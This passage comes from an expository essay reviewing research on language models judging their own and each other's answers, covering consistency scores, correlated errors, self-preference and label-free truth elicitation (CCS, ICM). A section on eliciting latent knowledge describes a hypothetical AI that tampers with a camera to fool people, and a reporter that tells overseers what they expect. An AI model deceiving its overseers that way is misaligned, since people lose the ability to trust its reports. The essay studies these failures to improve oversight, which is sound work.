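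The study offers almost no help in deciding whether to trust a single answer. Even within a model, it compares concepts rather than answers. The consistency scores come from separate tests, and the researchers never asked a model to judge its own reply to a clinical message. We don't know how many of the mistakes in those replies the models would have accepted as judges, so the study gives no false acceptance rate.

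### Ten models and an easy exam

The association comes from differences between models, so the effective sample is at most ten models. It may be nine, because according to an appendix the researchers left Gemini 3 Pro out of the clinical analysis, and 440 pairs over 49 concepts would fit nine models. The p-value of 0.036 also seems to have been calculated as if there were many models. With a standard adjustment for ten groups, the same estimate and standard error give a p-value of about 0.07. With so few models, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the result.

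Differences in ability could also explain why more consistent models repeat more mistakes. The regression tries to control for ability with MedQA accuracy, but this averages 0.90, which leaves little room to separate good models from very good ones. On the clinical messages, the same models range from 13% to 53%. A multiple-choice exam may also be a poor measure of whether a model will warn a patient who hasn't asked. If the weaker models also happen to score higher on consistency, the consistency coefficient will include some of the effect of their lower ability.

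The result also depends heavily on the test with the missing step. Removing that test lowers the coefficient from 1.116 to 0.617 and raises the p-value to 0.24. Removing any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, but only to between 0.056 and 0.081. The coefficient stays positive whichever test is removed.

Mancoridis and Hitzig connect the missing-step test to the clinical errors, many of which are omissions. But if the test measured how well a model notices omissions in its own explanations, we would expect models with high scores to leave out less when they advise patients. The result makes more sense if the test partly penalises knowledgeable judges, as in the example with prime numbers, or rewards judges that say "yes" to everything.

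### A habit of saying yes

The consistent reply is "yes" in all ten tests that ask for a yes-or-no verdict, even when the model has deliberately written something wrong, because the question is then whether it is wrong. A judge that always said "yes" and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would average 0.83 after chance correction, compared with the actual average of 0.66 in the clinical analysis. Subtracting the chance level doesn't stop such a judge from scoring well, because the consistent reply to the yes-or-no tests never varies.

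The agreement formula, ga + (1 − g)b, shows how such a habit could produce the dilemma. In the table above, Model B is right less often than Model A. If B's judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as A's, B's agreement would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, and A would be the more consistent model. But B's judge accepts answers more readily, so B's agreement is 86%, with 48 points coming from accepted wrong answers. If weaker models accept answers more readily, they will look more consistent and also make more clinical mistakes, without consistency causing any of them.

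Some models may be more inclined than others to say "yes", since the smaller Gemini models accepted figures more readily than the largest one in the tests on share prices and basketball scores. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a general "agreeableness bias" in language models used as judges, which recognise right answers well but reject too few wrong ones. But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Which answer a model favours probably depends on the model and the task. The dilemma depends only on some of the ten models saying "yes" more than others.

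When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give an example of a concept and list attributes the example really has, it later accepted only 39% of its own lists. When it had to include a wrong attribute, it confirmed every time that the list was faulty. A model that was only biased towards answering "no" would have failed the second test, so Sonnet seems to check for faults and find them. Some of its rejections in the first test may have been correct, in which case its low consistency came from good judging.

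Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating consistency from a tendency to say "yes" needs more work. They could make "no" the consistent reply half the time, as in Li and colleagues' randomised test. A quicker check would be to repeat the regression with only the two multiple-choice tests, where saying "yes" doesn't help. The published analysis removes only one test at a time.

### Asking the same clinical question ten times

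Repeated sampling compares individual answers. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) had seven open models answer each medical question ten times. The method uses no judge and measures whether a model gives the same answer each time, on the theory that its answers will be stable if it has learned the correct one and will vary if it hasn't.

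How well a model's self-agreement separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the questions. On LongHealth, which asks about long patient records, self-agreement averaged 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On emergency-department cases, which asked models to predict what happened to the patient after the visit, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. The AUROC for telling right from wrong answers was 0.73 on LongHealth but only 0.56 on the emergency cases, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

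Random errors change when the model tries again, but an error that comes from a fixed rule, such as always admitting patients of a certain age, recurs every time, and the agreement makes it look reliable. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that the method can't detect confident, reproducible errors, which they consider the most worrying kind in medicine.

The method still has some value as a filter. When the models answered only the half of the questions on which they were most consistent, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on LongHealth and 4.3 on the emergency cases. Taking a majority vote over the ten samples raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. Disagreement was therefore more useful for deciding which answers to send to a person than for finding better ones.

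A model can give the same answer every time and still make many errors. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five different prompts on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B. All eight matched on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Both experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the rates may be quite different for larger models or free-text advice.

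Asking the model to judge these unanimous answers helped only a little. Wang and colleagues found that P(True) separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Telling the model to play devil's advocate didn't change any of the 746 answers. New information did change some of them. The model searched a medical library for evidence against its own answer, then answered again with those documents available. With neutral instructions, 12.0% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.6% of the right ones.

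Answers that changed when challenged were much more likely to have been wrong initially than answers that didn't. But because far more answers were right to begin with, about 23 right answers changed, along with 12 wrong ones. The other 88 wrong answers stayed the same.

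## Replacing the judge with a different model

Outside documents made Qwen3-8B drop some of its unanimous wrong answers. Another model is also an outside source, and it is easy to consult. Using one as the judge also helps test why a model accepts its own wrong answers. If the cause is errors peculiar to that model, a judge from a different family should reject many of those answers. The new judge will still accept errors that both families learned from shared text.

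The new judge may be more accurate than the old one, in which case it will catch more errors even if both tend to make the same kinds of mistake. So it helps to start with two judges of equal accuracy.

### Two judges of equal accuracy

Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and two judges each give 20 wrong verdicts on the 100 answers. The first judge's errors are independent of the generator's, so it misjudges 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The second judge's errors mostly coincide with the generator's, and in 18 of its 20 wrong verdicts it accepts a wrong answer.

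| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Agreement with the generator | 62% | 86% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90% | 79% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 63% | 86% |

Both judges are 80% accurate, but an answer's chance of being right rises from 70% to 90% when the first judge accepts it, and only to 79% when the second does. The second judge rejects few answers, but nearly all of those are wrong, so its rejections are better evidence that an answer is wrong than the first judge's.

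Repeating the check can widen the difference. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as varying between wrong answers. A rate of 60% could mean that a judge accepts each of the 30 wrong answers with probability 0.6, or always accepts the same 18 and always rejects the other 12. If an answer has to pass three times, six or seven wrong answers get through in the first case (30 × 0.6³), but all 18 do in the second. The paper adds that researchers have to measure the rate on the generator's own errors, not on random ones.

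### Judges from other families

Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Filtering by the judge's verdicts raised accuracy most when the judge came from another family, and least when models judged themselves. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

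Family is only a rough guide to how different two models are. The DeepSeek models in this study are all Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, but the study counted them as a separate family. Lu and colleagues therefore also compared the text of the models' solutions. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other, within and across families.

With a different judge, checking still helped less with questions of fact. This could be because different model families learn the same false facts from the same text, or because the second model didn't know the facts.

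*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares using a different model with using a new session of the same model. When models reviewed the same material for errors, two sessions of one model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, while two different models shared 37% to 46%. Different models do seem to detect different problems, although the overlap could also be lower because some models report more findings than others.

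### Another model's surprise at an answer

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a second model to check an answer without asking that model for a verdict. The second model reads the question and the generator's answer in a single pass. This gives the probability that it would have written each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. In their example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

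They calculate two scores from this pass. Cross-model perplexity, or CMP, measures how unexpected the answer is to the second model:

CMP = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens).

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, CMP is 2, and if it gives every token 0.01, CMP is 100. Cross-model entropy, or CME, measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whichever token the generator chose:

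CME = average over positions of −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. CME is zero when the second model is certain of each token and about 2.3 when it finds ten tokens equally likely at every position. A high value of either score suggests an error. Both come from the second model's generating mode, since nobody asks it whether the answer is correct.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models from five families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma 3 (270 million), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). The tasks were MMLU, TriviaQA with and without a passage to read, and GSM8K (school maths problems). For each task they formed 14 or 15 pairs in which the second model was at least as accurate as the generator. The table gives average AUROCs for the pairs in which the second model's accuracy exceeded the generator's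 by more than five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Generator's perplexity | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Variation among ten of the generator's answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's verdict, as P(True) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
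| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The second model clearly helped on MMLU, where CMP beat the generator's entropy in 12 of the 15 pairs. On GSM8K, CMP and CME were only slightly better than the generator's entropy, and sampling ten answers from the generator worked better than either. On TriviaQA without a passage, the generator's entropy was slightly better than both cross-model scores, and sampling was better still. With a passage, CME was slightly better than the generator's entropy, but CMP was worse.

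The second model's explicit verdicts were close to guessing on everything except maths. Checking whether it gave the same answer worked much better, especially on GSM8K. Some of that success is due to ability, because Qwen2.5-7B solves 90% of these problems, so its answers are almost as good as an answer key.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that, on MMLU, a second model with different training is enough, even if it isn't more capable. Their results support this only weakly. In six pairs, the models were similar in size but came from different families. In the two pairs where OLMo was the generator, CMP did much better than the generator's own signals, but OLMo's entropy was no better than guessing. In the other four, the difference between CMP and the generator's perplexity ranged from −0.14 to +0.03.

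A second model from another family wasn't always the better choice either. For answers from the smallest Llama on MMLU, CMP had an AUROC of 0.82 with the larger Llama as the second model and 0.79 with Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen was more accurate. This may be because CMP also rises when the second model would have worded a right answer differently, and models from the same family may word things more alike.

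CMP picks out the errors that this kind of test is meant to find. When Llama 3 8B read OLMo's answers on MMLU, CMP was on average nine times higher when only OLMo was wrong than in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that different models disagreed more about wrong answers than right ones precisely when a model kept giving the same answer, which is where repeated sampling fails.

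### How often models make the same mistake

A second model can't help with errors it shares with the first, so it matters how common these are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models and more options per question, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

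Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy had a larger effect. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points.

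Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, with an answer marked right whenever it matched the judge's own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because shared mistakes counted as right answers, and underrated more accurate models, because right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with CAPA, a chance-corrected measure of the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each draws one from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each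 question has k options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

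"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies in 400 cases from the benchmark RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about six times in ten. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 failed together on market data more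 than twice as often as expected by chance.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Across six leading models, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

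Models can make correlated errors without having learned the same falsehood. Errors also cluster when some questions are harder than others, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, and they matter most for judges that are right over 90% of the time, because a few wrong labels could account for many of their supposed errors.

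*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that these explanations aren't enough. In it, 15 small models estimated quantities, so an answer could be too high or too low. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Difficulty alone could make both models' errors large, but it wouldn't push them in the same direction. An audit found likely mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, and removing the affected questions made little difference.

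### Whether judges favour their own text

A model might also accept its own answers because it prefers its own writing, whether or not it makes the same mistake when judging them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model compared its summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other two models. When two models judged the same pairs, with one summary from each model, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they couldn't both be judging quality correctly.

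The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 told its own from others with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles, both exceeded 90%. Trained models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it more strongly. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the author names attached to the summaries reversed the preferences of both GPT models. These results suggest that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, although Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove this.

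A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts independent quality ratings from the scores that models give themselves. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers and finds that stronger models favour themselves more but are mostly right to do so. They wrongly favour themselves mainly on questions they answered incorrectly.

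But a judge that can't answer a question may also prefer another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) measured how often judges preferred their own wrong or inferior answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong or inferior one from another model, and counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

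In their repeat of the news test, the effect disappeared. On average, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries slightly less than half of its vote, about 20 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. On MMLU, some larger models did favour themselves. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, based on only 50 questions. The overall results were similar, but noisier, when the other model had given the same wrong answer, so some of the remaining preference may be for wording.

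This makes it harder to interpret the judges' strong preference for their own errors in Jin and colleagues' medical tests. The researchers note that shared blind spots, answer style and other features of a model could all contribute.

### The errors that a second model can expose

A second model can expose errors that are peculiar to the generator, including those the generator repeats every time. It can also fill gaps in the generator's knowledge if its own is broader, and it should not favour the generator's wording as its own. But if both models have learned the same popular myth, the second will probably accept it too.

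Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, or 51 in all, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

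Some errors that two models share can still be detected from the models' internal activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on these activations and looked for false claims among those that both models' probes accepted. Of the 10% of these claims that their detector ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The useful signals came from each model separately rather than from comparing the two. But training the probes required claims that people had already labelled true or false.

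## Questions that no human can yet answer

Training such a probe, or measuring a false acceptance rate, requires knowing which answers are true. No one knows this for an open problem in mathematics, or for an old science-fiction story that nobody has identified from its plot. A model can still answer such a question and then judge its answer, and that judgement may be the only evidence of whether the answer is true.

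Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, studied this situation using 500 unanswered questions that people had posted online. They used language models to screen the answers and asked experts to check those that passed, which gives some independent evidence of how reliable the models' approval was.

### From three million questions to ten answers

The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer each other's questions. Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had many views and votes. GPT-4o then generated an answer to each, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed both the question and the answer. A question was kept only if o4-mini rated it clear, objective and solvable in principle, and estimated at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right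 and at most a 70% chance that experts could solve it. Human reviewers picked the final 500 from the 7,685 that remained. Most are about mathematics, science or computing.

If GPT-4o gave a wrong answer and o4-mini judged it correct, this filter probably removed the question. The remaining questions may therefore elicit fewer convincing wrong answers than unsolved questions in general. Some may also be unsolved only because few people tried, as Nie and colleagues concede.

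Eight models answered all 500 questions. The judge was OpenAI's o3, and every answer had to pass three stages:

1. From the answer alone, o3 works out what the question must have been and compares that with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage takes three verdicts, and a single negative one eliminates the answer.

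Of the 4,000 answers, 193 passed the screen. The strongest model, o3-pro, gave 75 of these and GPT-4o gave none. The 193 answers covered 144 questions. By 22 September 2025, experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, had checked answers to 91 of them and confirmed a correct answer to 10. Six of the ten were in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the screen missed.

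Ten out of 91 is 11%, but this is probably too low, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Depending on the 53 questions nobody had checked, the share with a correct answer could be from about 7% to 44%. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably solve more. Still, most of the answers experts checked were wrong, even though each had received nine positive verdicts in a row. The screen was useful because it saved experts from reading the other 3,807.

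The screen looks much better than this in a smaller check, but there both it and the human reviewers rejected nearly every answer. They reached the same verdict on 98 of 100 answers to 25 of the questions. The screen accepted only three answers and the humans one, so a judge that rejected everything would have matched the humans 99 times.

### How judging improves with ability

To test the judges properly, Nie and colleagues needed an answer key, so they turned to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark with known answers. Five models wrote 100 answers each, and about 13% were right. The paper doesn't list false acceptance rates, but they follow from its other figures:

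| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages each | 25% | 6% | 40% |

With a simple prompt, the answers Claude approved were right no more often than the answers overall, 13% of which were right. Even when two models had to approve an answer at every stage, six in ten of the accepted answers were wrong. A stricter screen didn't always help. When o3 had to give five verdicts per stage instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%, because the extra verdicts removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

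Nie and colleagues built the screen on the observation that judging improves faster than answering. From o3-mini to o3, accuracy at judging other models' answers rose more than accuracy at answering, and o3 reached about 65% as a judge when it could answer only 20% of the questions. These two figures aren't really comparable, because rejecting every answer in the table's test would have been 87% accurate, better than any judge in it, so a model can gain a lot of accuracy just by becoming harsher. A fairer measure is the difference between the first two columns, which is 10 points for o3-mini and about 33 for o3, so o3 is a much better judge by that measure too.

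Better answerers aren't always better judges. With simple prompts, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. With the three stages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged answers more accurately than o3-mini, although o3-mini was better at answering. Some of these reversals may again come from differences in strictness. With the three stages, o3-mini still accepted about 77% of the answers, but only about 13% were right.

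The rates on exam questions don't carry over exactly to the unsolved ones. A screen that accepts 11% of wrong answers, and right ones more often, should pass at least 11% of any model's answers. But the screen passed only 8.8% of o3's answers to the unsolved questions and none of GPT-4o's. Its false acceptance rate for those models must have been lower on these questions, but nobody can measure how much lower without knowing the correct answers.

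### Why the truth might fit together best

Some researchers hope to use coherence to judge answers that no human can check. True statements are always consistent with each other, because they describe the same world, whereas a false statement contradicts some of the true ones. A model that believes 61 is larger than 72 will reach a contradiction when it subtracts one from the other, and it can keep the error only by changing a good deal of other arithmetic. Separate mistakes also tend to be inconsistent with each other. So the simplest way of labelling a large set of claims as true or false without contradictions might be the correct one.

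*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns, Ye and colleagues, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It doesn't rely on the model's stated verdicts. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it gives the model one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A small probe reads the model's internal activations and assigns each text a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe, without any labels, to minimise

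(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalises a probe that avoids contradictions by assigning 0.5 to every answer. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this formula doesn't favour truth over any other property that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether the number of letters is even. If p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, both terms are zero for every question, which is a perfect score. A hundred questions allow 2¹⁰⁰ such splits, all with the same score. One of them is the truth, and another has every answer backwards, like the swapped cities in the consensus game. CCS can't distinguish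 these two, so researchers use an answer key to decide which side of the probe to call "true".

The proof doesn't show which split CCS will find in practice. A simple probe can't represent most of them, and the result depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. The most prominent feature might still be truth, so Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes normally did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

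Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the next test added the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave deliberately wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Her opinion of the text being classified never appeared, but almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic.

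Better consistency rules could exclude bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they could exclude Alice's beliefs, because a person's beliefs are also largely consistent. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would pass the same rules. The counterargument is that only a few such sets will be prominent, so researchers could find them all and then identify the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

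### The human simulator

The most troublesome rival is what a typical human would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after different sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences might look good only because they tamper with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere, even though the footage doesn't show it.

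The obvious remedy is to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers in simple cases, and the hope is that the reporter will go on answering honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
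- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would conclude.

In the simple cases, people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and training can't distinguish them. Any mistake in the labels would favour the simulator, which reproduces it. The two reporters' answers differ only when the AI finds a plan that fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

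A human simulator would do very well on any test of agreement. It would answer that the diamond is in the vault and, as judge, accept that answer. It would also reject the claim that the diamond is gone, however it was worded, because all its replies come from one person's view of the same footage. This mistake is worse than an ordinary popular myth because nobody has noticed it, whereas TruthfulQA's questions have sources that correct the mistake.

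Questions that people can't answer might expose the simulator. It should be unsure about an open conjecture, while a reporter that translates the model's own knowledge could be confident. This test doesn't work for the vault, because the people watching the footage see a diamond and feel sure it is there.

### Training on labels that predict each other

Despite these objections, a more elaborate use of coherence has worked surprisingly well. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label whole datasets with no answer key and then trained them on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

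U = α × Σ log P(label | its question, all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures how well the labels predict each other. The method hides one label at a time, shows the model the rest and checks what probability it gives the hidden one. If the model gives each of four hidden labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.4, and if it gives each 0.5, the sum is about −2.8. The number α sets how much weight the sum gets relative to contradictions, which the method finds using simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

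Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a question and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
2. It resolves any contradictions this causes, which can mean changing old labels.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it occasionally keeps the change anyway, and less and less often as the search goes on.

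The table shows accuracy on new questions after training Llama 3.1 models on different labels. The last column gives the accuracy of CCS with the most favourable choice of layer and direction.

| Task | Human or benchmark labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
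| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The TruthfulQA result is good evidence for the hopeful side. If myths fitted together better than the truth, the search should have settled on them, but it ended up 91% right. Some of this accuracy may come from the answers' wording, which can reveal which one is true, or from training text that corrects these myths.

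Guessing a blogger's gender is the only one of these tasks that people do badly. Five annotators guessed correctly about 60% of the time, while ICM was correct almost 80% of the time. So a model's coherence can bring out an ability that people lack. But gender is a familiar concept, and the training text contains many writers whose gender is clear.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours mentioning the sun. The method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. Its answers to questions beyond human knowledge therefore depend heavily on which concept of "true" the model has learned. If that concept is "what is the case", it may extend to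 new questions, but if it is closer to "what informed people say", ICM will find that instead. Either concept would have produced the same table.

ICM's mistakes also differ from random ones. When the researchers made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had random errors, models learned less from it. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels more closely match the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining mistakes are ones the model would tend to accept when judging answers.

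The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. Another Claude reward model gave these scores, so the result partly measures how highly one model rates another. On a benchmark of reward models, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels scored higher than the one trained on ICM labels. The difference was large on two difficult test sets, where most reward models scored close to chance.

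### Harder tests of coherence

Real questions that no one can answer are messier than these datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on data with three complications. They did not run ICM itself, but they ran CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels a dataset using its previous labels as examples.

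Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a distraction to the prompt by mentioning that someone agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. For statements by politicians and other public figures, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method produced labels that followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

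The next test used one-sided training data. A method for finding dangerous computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on, and with 99% or 100% harmless examples, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on an easy, labelled task (which of two numbers is larger) reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. The final test mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths.

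Combining several methods helped somewhat, but never reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels and so couldn't tell that a method had found political leaning instead of truth.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives some idea of when coherence should work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to all its answers. A set of answers with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits to describe, and a more probable set takes fewer, so maximising coherence means choosing the shortest description. Statisticians often prefer short descriptions because they are less likely to fit accidents in the data. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data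 well. That condition is plausible for school maths. But a model that has learned from human text approximates what people write, so for a question that no human can answer, whether the condition holds is close to what we wanted to find out.

### What a contradiction proves

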